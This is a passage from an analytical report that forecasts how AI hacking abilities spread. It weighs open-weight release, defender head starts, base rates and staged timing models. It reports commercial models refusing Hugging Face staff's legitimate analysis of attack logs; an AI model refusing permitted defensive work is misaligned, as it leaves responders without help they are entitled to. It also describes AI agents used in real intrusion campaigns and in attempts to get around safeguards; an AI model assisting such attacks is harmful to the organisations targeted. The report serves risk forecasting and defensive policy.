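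Attackers had exploited only one of the 126 CVEs, a count that is even harder to interpret. If defenders fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, there may never be an attack to record, so a very successful project and one that found only unimportant flaws could both end up with one exploited CVE. The number of systems still running the vulnerable versions would be much more useful. Attackers can also study a published fix, so anyone who installs updates slowly can lose the head start and face a patch gap instead.

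### When is a head start long enough?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model of this problem. A developer gives a new AI model to selected defenders and plans to release it to everyone after a time τ. The head start works only if

T_P < min(T_S, τ).

T_P is when the defenders have protection in place, which can be long after they get the model. T_S is when sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute by any route. If both events have a constant chance of happening each day, the probability of success is

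P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is 1 divided by the defenders' average time and λ is 1 divided by the attackers' average time.

For example, suppose attackers take 143 days on average, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The chance of protection arriving first is then:

| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Public release after 14 days | After 90 days | No public release |
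|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 48% | 87% | 88% |
| 70 days | 17% | 57% | 67% |
| 365 days | 4% | 16% | 28% |

Fast defenders gain almost nothing from a window longer than 90 days. Slow defenders will probably fail even if the developer never releases the model, so helping them install fixes would do more good than extending the window.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers have the same chance of getting the ability each day. That assumption suits stolen accounts, which attackers might get at any time, better than open-weight models, which take months to build. If there were no public release and attackers always had to wait exactly 143 days, defenders who took 70 days on average would succeed 87% of the time instead of 67%.

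Commey also considers the defenders who are not selected and have to find a substitute themselves. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the ability than these defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes at a higher rate. With discount rate ρ, which makes later years count for less, each group's expected access time is

A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

In Commey's illustrative case, the discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, and attackers take 1.05 years on average to gain access while defenders take 1.43. Attackers therefore get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, which gives attackers an advantage of about two months.

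Restricting the model may still be better than releasing it. After one year of restriction, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would therefore raise the share with access by 39 percentage points among these attackers and 50 among the defenders, but by nearly 100 among opportunistic attackers, who have almost no chance of getting a substitute while access is restricted.

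Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Permanent restriction was best in only 8% of combinations when Commey used narrower ranges for the assumptions, and in 32% with wider ones. It also did much better when Commey assumed more opportunistic misuse.

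The model assumes that attackers and defenders get substitutes independently. This is doubtful when the substitute is an open-weight model, because GLM-5.3 reached both groups on the same day. The model also treats access as all or nothing, although GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws than at carrying out long attacks. Commey acknowledges both simplifications and lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. AISI's open-weight lag, which AISI treats as preparation time, measures neither.

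### Do open models help defenders enough?

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in is a good argument for open models. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey reports that they first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

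This is one incident, and nobody tested how long the same work would have taken with another model. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model as a fallback. Providers could also approve trusted responders in advance, which would reduce the need for open weights in such cases.

Defenders have a harder time using AI for prevention. According to Martin, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. PHP's developers, for example, had a warning in 2024 and still could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other people's software. Whittaker says the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same. A project that receives 15 valid reports a week but can fix only ten flaws will accumulate 260 unfixed flaws in a year, and a model that is better at finding flaws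 would only add to the backlog.

VulnCheck is more optimistic. It expects that giving defenders stronger models will do more to help them secure software than to help attackers find flaws first. This is plausible for new flaws in well-funded products, because the makers can fix them before anyone else knows about them. Stronger models for defenders matter less against attacks that use known weaknesses, as the autumn attacks did.

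When nobody maintains a system, open weights probably help attackers more than defenders. An attacker's agent can try a known exploit on the day the weights come out, while the defender has to find the system, test the fix and install it. In Commey's model, when both sides receive the weights at the same time, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the weights before attackers do. Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks, and half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch, so defenders don't seem to meet that condition.

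Defenders can protect systems they can't patch by taking them offline, which blocks remote attacks even through flaws that nobody has found yet. KBY Technologies summarises the advice in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Public websites can go offline only briefly, as hundreds did in October, but many firewall control panels and forgotten test servers don't need to be publicly reachable.

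## Can past exploitation rates anchor a forecast for AI agents?

Past exploitation rates are a reasonable starting point for forecasting attacks in which AI agents use known weaknesses, as most attackers' agents did in the autumn of 2026. They are much less useful for agents that write new exploits, because the rates come from a time when few people could write them.

Forecasters call this approach reference class forecasting. They choose a set of similar past cases (the reference class) and work out how often or how fast the outcome occurred in them (the base rate). They then adjust that figure for what is different this time. Starting with the base rate makes them less likely to be swayed by a vivid story, but the forecast still depends on which past cases they count as similar.

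*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) calculates a base rate for worms that destroy or lock data. Two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, which gives a chance of about 13% a year. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 66 years to one every two years. Both worms also used the same leaked exploit, so they could count as a single event, which would halve the rate. Counting all large worms since 1998 would give a much higher rate, because individual hackers regularly launched them until about 2005.

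### Three reference classes

| Reference class | What it measures | Past cases | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vulnerabilities | Whether and when someone first attacks a flaw | Thousands | Attackers eventually use roughly 1.5% to 6% |
| Techniques and packaged tools | Time until many groups use a method | A handful | From two or three months (ARTEX) to never (Spectre) |
| AI abilities in open-weight models | Time until anyone can download a comparable model | A few models | Four to seven months |

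Single vulnerabilities have by far the best data, but a flaw becomes less useful to attackers as people install the patch, while an AI model can move on to the next flaw. This reference class also counts each flaw separately, so an agent that can exploit a thousand flaws would appear in it a thousand times, or not at all if it only attacks flaws already on the lists.

Techniques and tools resemble AI agents more closely, because they too are ways of working that attackers can use against many targets. But there are few cases, and people remember the famous ones. Nobody keeps a list of attack tools that found no users. Even similar tools can have very different histories, as the attack frameworks HexStrike and ARTEX did.

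The open-weight lag measures how soon people gain access to an ability, not whether they use it. Almost every ability of a closed model probably reaches open models eventually, so a forecaster who used that share as the base rate for attacks would predict that almost every ability will be used in attacks. The lag also varies from test to test.

These classes cover different parts of the process, so a forecaster can use more than one. The open-weight lag can be used to estimate when attackers can get an ability, past tools to estimate how quickly they adopt it, and single vulnerabilities to estimate how long each exploit stays useful.

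### The case for anchoring

The best argument for using past rates is that agents have mostly attacked known weaknesses. Agents that rely on unpatched servers are limited by how many servers remain unpatched, so old data on patching still indicate how many targets they have, though not how many attackers will go after those targets.

Even with AI, attackers need a reason to attack, and criminals still have to find victims who will pay. The work-averse model explains why criminals keep using old exploits that make money. But AI changes how much work it takes to try something new, and attackers in Allodi and colleagues' data readily added a second exploit when doing so took almost no work.

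Profit also matters less to some attackers than to others. Individuals released many of the worms that appeared between 1998 and 2005, and states have carried out the recent major worm attacks. Halstead and Righetti think individuals stopped mainly because better security made worms too hard to write. If they are right, the base rate has been low since 2009 more because attackers lacked the skill than because they were unwilling, and it could rise again if AI supplies that skill.

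Finally, most methods that work in a demonstration never spread. For agents that attack known weaknesses, this argument is out of date, because they have already spread. It is still relevant to agents that write new exploits, but it is easy to apply wrongly. Cyentia Institute's figures imply that only 53 in 10,000 published CVEs ever had attacks that reached 1% of organisations. If an AI model makes exploits for n flaws, and each has that same chance independently, the chance that at least one spreads this far is

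1 − (1 − 0.0053)ⁿ.

This probability is 41% for 100 exploits and 93% for 500. The chances are not really independent, since many of the exploits might fail for the same reason. But even if the base rate for single flaws is very low, the ability to exploit many of them can have a high probability of leading to a widespread attack.

### The case against anchoring

No patch can remove a model's general hacking ability, but defenders can patch the individual flaws it finds. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage for two weeks to three months after a more capable model comes out, because AI speeds up finding flaws and writing patches much more than installing those patches. Defenders could start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that its makers have tested with AI replaces older versions.

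That schedule suits well-maintained software best. After attackers exploited Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, owners had patched 80% of servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23. But about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch. There is no patch for the hacking ability itself, and this therefore matters most where owners are slow to fix individual flaws.

One model can also serve many attackers at once. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two-thirds of these accounts had used AI to build attack tools such as malware. The number of attackers may be lower than 832 because one group can hold many accounts.

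Sudden jumps in use are likely when groups share a model, because hundreds of them can gain an ability on the same day. EternalBlue's publication also gave every attacker the same exploit at once, so leaked tools are a better comparison for AI agents than ordinary vulnerabilities.

Frontier AI models also keep improving. AISI had to revise its estimate of the speed of progress within three months, and new models then exceeded the revised trend. Forecasts tied to a particular level of ability can go out of date just as quickly. Intervals such as the lag between frontier and open-weight models also change, but they stay useful for longer because a forecaster can apply them to each new model.

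With so few past cases, forecasts should have wide ranges, but they should still use base rates. The alternative is expert judgement, and experts also have few past cases to learn from.

### How official forecasts have turned out

Britain's NCSC published forecasts of AI's effect on hacking in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026. It uses a fixed set of probability terms. In the British government's standard version of this scale, each term stands for a range:

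| Term | Probability | Example from the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will further shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation (May 2025) |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Ransomware attackers will use AI-powered malware against critical British infrastructure by 2028 (autumn 2026) |
| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 (autumn 2026) |
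| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences don't keep up (May 2025) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 (May 2025) |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 (May 2025) |

The first forecast, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, judged more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. This was about right, since Anthropic detected the first publicly known agent-run campaign in September 2025. The forecast also predicted that, over the next two years, AI would give attackers little or no help with moving between machines inside a network. That now looks too low, because Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in that campaign, probably including this stage.

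The same assessment treats increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers are using AI effectively. This is a poor test, because all three can increase for many other reasons.

In May 2025 the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones, and most groups to repurpose commercial and open-source models. The autumn attacks fit both predictions well. It is harder to judge the forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured network without help in November 2026, but only in a laboratory. In most of the real campaigns, people still chose the targets. The agent Unit 42 described chose its own targets, but its attack was not very advanced.

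A single miss would not prove much, because it takes many scorable forecasts to tell skill from luck, and the NCSC has published few. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If "unlikely" means 30%, the forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

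The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time from disclosure to exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. A miss on a judgement this confident would be more informative than a miss on a less confident one. VulnCheck's count of CVEs exploited within a month showed no such acceleration up to June 2026. The prediction could still come true, but the claim that the time had already shrunk to days is doubtful, since VulnCheck's median was 80 days even in 2026.

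The latest forecast, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, runs to 2028. Martin reports that the agency expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in their operations by then, but expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives the judgement about old technology. That judgement now looks cautious, because by late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses. Nobody can say whether the prediction has already come true without a definition of "at scale".

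The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, made a much bolder statement in June 2026. Martin reports that they warned of AI transforming attack and defence, and said "The timeline is not years, it is months". In the agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk*, this line follows a prediction that AI models will exceed the industry's expectations, so it concerns what models can do more than how many attackers will use them.

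Events since June loosely support the statement. The rise in AI-assisted attacks began about three months later, and AISI's hardest cyber range was solved about five months later. But the agencies gave no probability and didn't define what would count as a transformation. A surge in vulnerabilities found by defenders could make the statement true even without more attacks.

### Models that start from a baseline

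A quantitative risk model can combine a base rate with estimates of what AI changes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, first with little or no AI and then with AI. For each, they calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

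If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected damage would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). The chance of success is itself a product of the chances that each step works, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Five steps that each work 70% of the time give a 17% chance of success. Raising each step to 80% almost doubles that, to 33%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. The cyber models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses such networks, to help decide how much risk is too much. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* explains that asking experts only for the total risk would hide where it comes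 from. Estimating the factors separately lets people see exactly what they disagree about.

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell in ransomware attacks on large companies and in espionage by the most capable states. The estimates for these scenarios came from language models playing the role of experts, and the rationale was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is plausible, because the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had to check results that Claude had invented. However, the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which may explain part of the fall.

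Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than probabilities. The number of attackers is the most important factor in forecasting how hacking ability spreads, and it is one of the factors experts agree on least.

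Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their most capable scenario has also become dated quickly. It assumes an AI that can reliably do every task in the two benchmarks they used. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks in one of them, Cybench. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of that benchmark, according to Epoch AI.

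### A survey about worms

Halstead and Righetti's survey is more relevant to what happens when many people gain the ability to write exploits. In each round between July 2025 and January 2026, 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered questions about "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, give an attacker extensive control of a machine and need no action by the victim. Halstead and Righetti put the market price of such exploits at around $10 million.

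The survey asked respondents to suppose that access to an open-weight AI model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the ability | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
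| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chances in the "no further AI progress" columns, which follow from the reported increases of 3.5 and 3 times, are roughly in line with the historical record. The expected damages in the same columns are about ten times higher than the record, and Halstead and Righetti consider them implausible. So even respondents who had just read a report on past worms could give estimates far from the base rate, depending on how the survey asked the question.

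The respondents also seem to have expected the ability too late. The survey's summary gives median arrival dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative, and find it hard to rule out that an open model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the condition. Tests of models alone can't show whether it would, because the condition concerns what moderately skilled people can do with a model's help.

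### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, several people warned about what would happen if everyone had a model like it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects examples. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned that the consequences "could be severe", and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos if attackers had it. Responding to critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50.

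Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the alarm was excessive. Lambert's April post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, pointed out that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed. Lambert expected open models to reproduce a laboratory's new abilities after 6 to 18 months, and guessed that running a model as large as Mythos might take about 100 data-centre chips and $10,000 a day. But Lambert admitted not knowing how much specialised training the model had received or how many flaws defenders could fix in time.

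Later evidence counts against the hardware argument. Epoch AI spent only about $1,000 on computing for each successful attack with GLM-5.3, although finding a setup that worked cost much more. The predicted delay is harder to judge. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but Lambert was counting from the day a laboratory first has an ability, which is earlier than the announcement.

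On 6 October, Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Lambert thought there would have been more incidents, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. The main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level as Mythos, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites a test that supports the comparison, in which the GLM-5.3 model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

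A month is too short to tell, however. Double extortion took eight to ten months to reach about half of Coveware's cases, and even ARTEX took two or three months to spread. The NCSC later dated the marked rise in attacks it reported to September, so some of the change was already under way when Lambert saw little sign of it. But attackers using ARTEX mostly ran cheaper DeepSeek models, so the rise is not good evidence that a Mythos-class model causes a disaster.

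On 30 October, after PHP2Shell and a series of other critical flaws, Lambert still largely stood by this argument but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe.

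Events in the autumn can't settle what an April release would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. If they fixed the most dangerous flaws in that time, a calm September would be evidence that the delay worked, and an April release could still have been much worse. If they fixed few of them, a calm September would support Lambert's view.

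"Fine" and "disaster" are also vague enough that both sides could claim they were right. Epoch AI expected wide access to such abilities to greatly increase successful attacks unless people patched much faster, which is compatible with Lambert's acceleration. The worm survey covers a more extreme outcome, with estimates of a 15% to 41% chance of a $10 billion worm in a year. That is about three times the risk without the ability, though a year with no such worm would still be more likely than not.

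Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals with open models may cause billions of dollars in damage, but distinguishes this from a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which might give no warning. This is a good reason to let evidence from early attacks guide policy if the damage builds up gradually, but it applies less well to worms. WannaCry spread for only about seven hours before someone triggered its accidental kill switch, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. After such an attack, a government could restrict the next model, but the attackers would still have copies of the one they used.

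## How would one build the forecast, and how far do open weights move it?

A forecast of how fast an ability spreads needs a starting date, an end event and an estimate for each stage in between. The example below starts from the ability that GPT-6 Astra showed on AISI's Zero Energy range. It puts widespread use about 15 months after the model's release, around December 2027. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the example is only an illustration. With the same kind of inputs, an open-weight release brings the date forward by about four months.

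### Where the clock starts

The forecast is for the ability to break into a fairly well-secured network without human help, when nobody has planted a way in. It counts from GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, because AISI measures the open-weight lag between release dates. OpenAI's announcement said a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that the company planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Attackers could therefore try to misuse the hosted model from early September.

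The range was easier to break into than a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. Attackers who want to break into well-defended companies may need a model better than GPT-6 Astra, in which case September is too early a start. But even the people who built the range expected it "to hold for a lot longer," according to AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, whom Constantin quotes.

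### Something to count

The end event is a half-year for which VulnCheck counts more than 300 CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. The count for the first half of 2026 was about 200, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. Chance alone would typically move a count of 200 by about 14, so a rise to 300 would mean something had changed.

The counting itself might explain the extra 100. Another new source as productive as CrowdSec, with its 64 first reports, could supply more than half of them. VulnCheck also warns that counts for recent CVEs will probably keep growing as more evidence arrives. A fair rule would be to take each half-year's count 90 days after the half-year ends, and to publish a second count that uses only the sources VulnCheck had in June 2026.

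The threshold is also harder to reach than it looks. Of the vulnerabilities newly exploited in early 2026, 116 had evidence of attack on or before the day of publication, and another 75 had it within the following 31 days. Attackers who get better at turning published fixes into exploits can increase only the second number. If the first stayed the same, the second would have to rise to about 185, about two and a half times its current level, to reach the threshold.

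Most importantly, the count misses much of what people fear because it records newly attacked flaws rather than attackers. The autumn's AI-assisted attacks relied on known weaknesses, so they could double again without changing the count. The count is a reasonable indicator of the ability to exploit new flaws quickly, but a poor indicator of AI-driven crime in general.

### Three stages and their ranges

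Three stages have to pass between the release of GPT-6 Astra and the end event. Attackers at large have to get an adequate substitute for the model, somebody has to package that substitute into a tool that ordinary attackers can run, and many groups have to start using the tool against new flaws. The fast, middle and slow values in this table are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the length of each stage.

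| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an adequate substitute | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months | AISI's lags of 4 to 7 months in 2026 and 6 to 10 months in 2025 |
| Packaging into tools | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | Fast value from EternalBlue and ARTEX; the others are guesses |
| Adoption by many attackers | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months | Fast value from ARTEX; slow value a little above double extortion's 8 to 10 months; middle value a guess |

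The access range extends beyond AISI's latest figures because AISI found longer lags on whole intrusions than on short tasks, and warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps after February.

Epoch AI's index provides a rough check. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best closed score rose from 157 in March to GPT-6 Astra's 171, or about 2.3 points a month. GLM-5.3 scored 160 when its weights came out at the end of August. If open models improve at the same pace, one will reach 171 in 4.7 months, in the second half of January 2027, which is near the fast end of the range. But the index relies on short tests, so a model that reaches 171 might still fail on Zero Energy.

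The packaging stage is the hardest to find sources for. EternalBlue and ARTEX each took about a month, but HexStrike was around for a year without catching on in the same way. A Bass curve would describe adoption in more detail than three numbers, but it needs two coefficients that nobody has measured for attack tools.

### Adding them up

Adding the three middle values gives 14 months, but this ignores the long slow tails. A simple way to include them is to weight each stage's fast, middle and slow values at 30%, 40% and 30%, then work through all 27 combinations. Oil geologists use the same weights, known as Swanson's rule, for uncertain reserves. All three stages are fast in 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), for a total of 7 months, and all three are slow in another 2.7%, for a total of 28 months.

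Sorting the 27 totals gives a median of 15 months and an 80% interval of 10 to 23 months. The median falls in early December 2027, counting from 3 September 2026, and the interval runs from July 2027 to August 2028.

The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the stages as independent. A very capable open model would also make tools easier to build and more attractive to use, so the stages may all be fast or all slow. If they always moved together, the interval would be 7 to 28 months, and the median would hardly change.

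These figures also assume that every step in the chain happens. Attackers might never need an agent this good, or defenders might patch fast enough to make new flaws unprofitable. Suppose, as a guess, that there is a 30% chance the ability never pushes VulnCheck's count over 300. The median then moves from 15 months to 19, and the interval has no upper end, because more than 10% of the probability is on "never". Many published forecasts give only the date "if it happens", which may make them look more alarming than intended.

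NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, a period that ends about three months after the example's interval does. The similar end dates mean little because the two forecasts are about different events.

### Several routes at once

The access stage above assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model. They can also misuse hosted access, steal the weights, or distil a model. Commey treats such routes as competing, so the wait ends when the first one succeeds. If the routes are independent and each has a constant monthly chance of succeeding, their rates add.

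Suppose open release has a rate of 1/6 a month, misused hosted access 1/12, and theft or distillation 1/24. These are invented rates, and they correspond to average waits of 6, 12 and 24 months for each route alone. Together they give

1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 7/24 a month,

so the average wait is 24/7, or 3.4 months. The chance of access within t months is 1 − e^(−7t/24), which is 83% for six months. Without open release the total rate is 1/8. The average wait rises to 8 months, and the chance of access within six months falls to 53%.

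On these numbers, open release more than halves the wait, although another route comes first in three cases out of seven. The result depends heavily on the rate for hosted access, which is also the hardest to observe. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%, but the wait need not grow fivefold, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and each one gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

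The routes are also probably not independent. For example, an open-weight developer can catch up through distillation, so the same work may advance two routes. A free model would also give criminals less reason to steal one.

### Why open release doesn't have a constant rate

With a constant rate, an open model that has not yet caught up is as likely to do so in the seventh month as in the first. If the average wait is six months, 39% of open models would catch up within three months, 20% would take between four and seven, and 31% would take more than seven. But AISI measured lags of four, five, just under seven and more than seven months, and none under three.

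General ability shows the same pattern. Raschka gives lags at release for five flagship open-weight models: 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. The lags average 107 days, with a standard deviation of 46 days, or 43% of the average. If open-weight models caught up at a constant rate, the standard deviation would equal the average.

These five lags are useful for estimating the width of the distribution but not its centre. Kimi K3 has the 95-day lag, but it scored only 32.2% overall in the joint British and American hacking assessment, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

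The reason for the narrow spread is probably that building a model takes several steps in a row. A developer has to gather data, train, test and release, and can't do the last step in the first week. Commey notes that the durations of sequential steps add, and that the total then generally stops following a constant rate. Suppose open release takes six such steps, each lasting one month on average. The chance that no open model has caught up after t months is

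S(t) = e^(−t) × (1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24 + t⁵/120).

The average is still six months, but the standard deviation is now 2.4 months, or 41% of the average. About 48% of open models would take between four and seven months. The other two routes can keep their constant rates, because someone could misuse an account or steal weights at almost any time.

| Chance that some attacker has access | No open release | All three routes, constant rates | All three routes, open release in six steps |
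|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 months | 31% | 58% | 37% |
| Within 6 months | 53% | 83% | 79% |
| Within 9 months | 68% | 93% | 96% |
| Within 12 months | 78% | 97% | 99% |
| Average wait | 8.0 months | 3.4 months | 4.1 months |

With the six steps, open weights add only 6 percentage points to the chance of access within three months, but 26 points within six months and 29 within nine. With the constant rates, they add 27 points within three months. The two versions would lead to very different advice on how urgently to patch, even though their average waits differ by less than a month.

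The versions also differ in how their forecasts change as time passes. By 3 December, three months had passed with no open-weight model known to have solved Zero Energy. A constant rate gives a 39% chance of open release in the next three months, the same as in September. The six-step version gives 51%, because the developers should be further along.

### The effect on the whole forecast

Access is the first of the three stages, so it only partly determines the final date. The next table keeps the ranges for packaging and adoption and changes only the access stage. Its last two rows use rounded values from the six-step version and the version without open release.

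| Routes available | Access: fast, middle, slow | Median to end event | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release only | 4, 6, 10 months | 15 months | 10 to 23 months |
| Open release, hosted misuse, theft or distillation | 1, 4, 7 months | 12 months | 7 to 20 months |
| Hosted misuse, theft or distillation | 1, 6, 18 months | 16 months | 9 to 29 months |

Removing open release from the full set of routes raises the median delay from 12 months to 16 and the slow end from 20 months to 29. Open weights therefore do more to rule out a long delay than to create a very short one.

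Four months is probably too low for widespread use. The competing-routes calculation ends when the first attacker gets access, but a group that steals a model will usually keep it to itself, and a reseller of hosted access can suddenly lose its accounts. Neither route gives hundreds of groups a model the way a download does. Adoption would probably also be slower without open weights, but the table leaves it unchanged. Because access for one attacker is not widespread access, the main forecast uses only open release for access, even though some attacker will probably get access sooner.

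On the other hand, future releases arguably matter less if a weaker open model is already good enough for the end event, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have downloaded.

### A back-test on Mythos Preview

Applying the same three stages to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, puts the end event in July 2027, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to March 2028. But the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, about five months after the announcement, while the fastest of the 27 combinations takes seven months.

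The forecast appears much too slow, but the two events differ because the NCSC was describing AI-assisted attacks in general and published no count of new flaws. The rise also has at least three explanations that have little to do with Mythos Preview.

One is that people had already built the tools to test defences. If people build tools while they wait for a better model, access and packaging overlap, so the forecast should count only the longer of the two instead of their sum. This lowers the median for the whole chain from 15 months to 12, with an interval of 8 to 18. The fastest combination now takes six months, which is still longer than five.

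Older models may also have been good enough. ARTEX's operators mostly used cheap DeepSeek models, so they didn't need a substitute for Mythos Preview. Removing access and packaging from the forecast leaves only adoption, with a middle value of five months. That fits the back-test only by coincidence, because the count starts at Mythos Preview's announcement, which is the wrong starting date if attackers didn't need a model like it. Counting from ARTEX's release in July gives about two months, which equals the fast value because the example took that value from ARTEX.

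Finally, the rise may have had other causes. Lambert describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, including PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, that people called "Black October". These disclosures gave attackers more flaws to try, which could explain some of the later activity, but they can't have started a rise in September. Better detection and new labels could also explain some of the reported increase, and officials did not date its start to September until November.

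The second explanation fits the evidence best, since we know which models the attackers chose and the weaknesses were old. If it is right, the autumn attacks are evidence of how quickly people adopt a cheap tool, but are almost no help in estimating how long a new frontier ability takes to spread.

The access stage can be tested more directly. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days (4.7 months) after Mythos Preview was announced, within the range of 4 to 10 months. The match was imperfect, but many forecasters would have expected a longer wait. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, and adding that to AISI's usual lag of 4 to 7 months would have predicted a substitute after 11 to 14 months. A model far ahead of the trend apparently doesn't give defenders that much extra time, although this is a single case.

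The full chain from Mythos Preview has not had time to finish, so VulnCheck's counts for late 2026 and early 2027 will be its first fair test. If the count for the second half of 2026 is above 300, either the stage ranges are too long or something else has raised the count.

### Which input matters most

Fixing one stage at its fast or slow value, while the other two keep their full ranges, shows how much each contributes.

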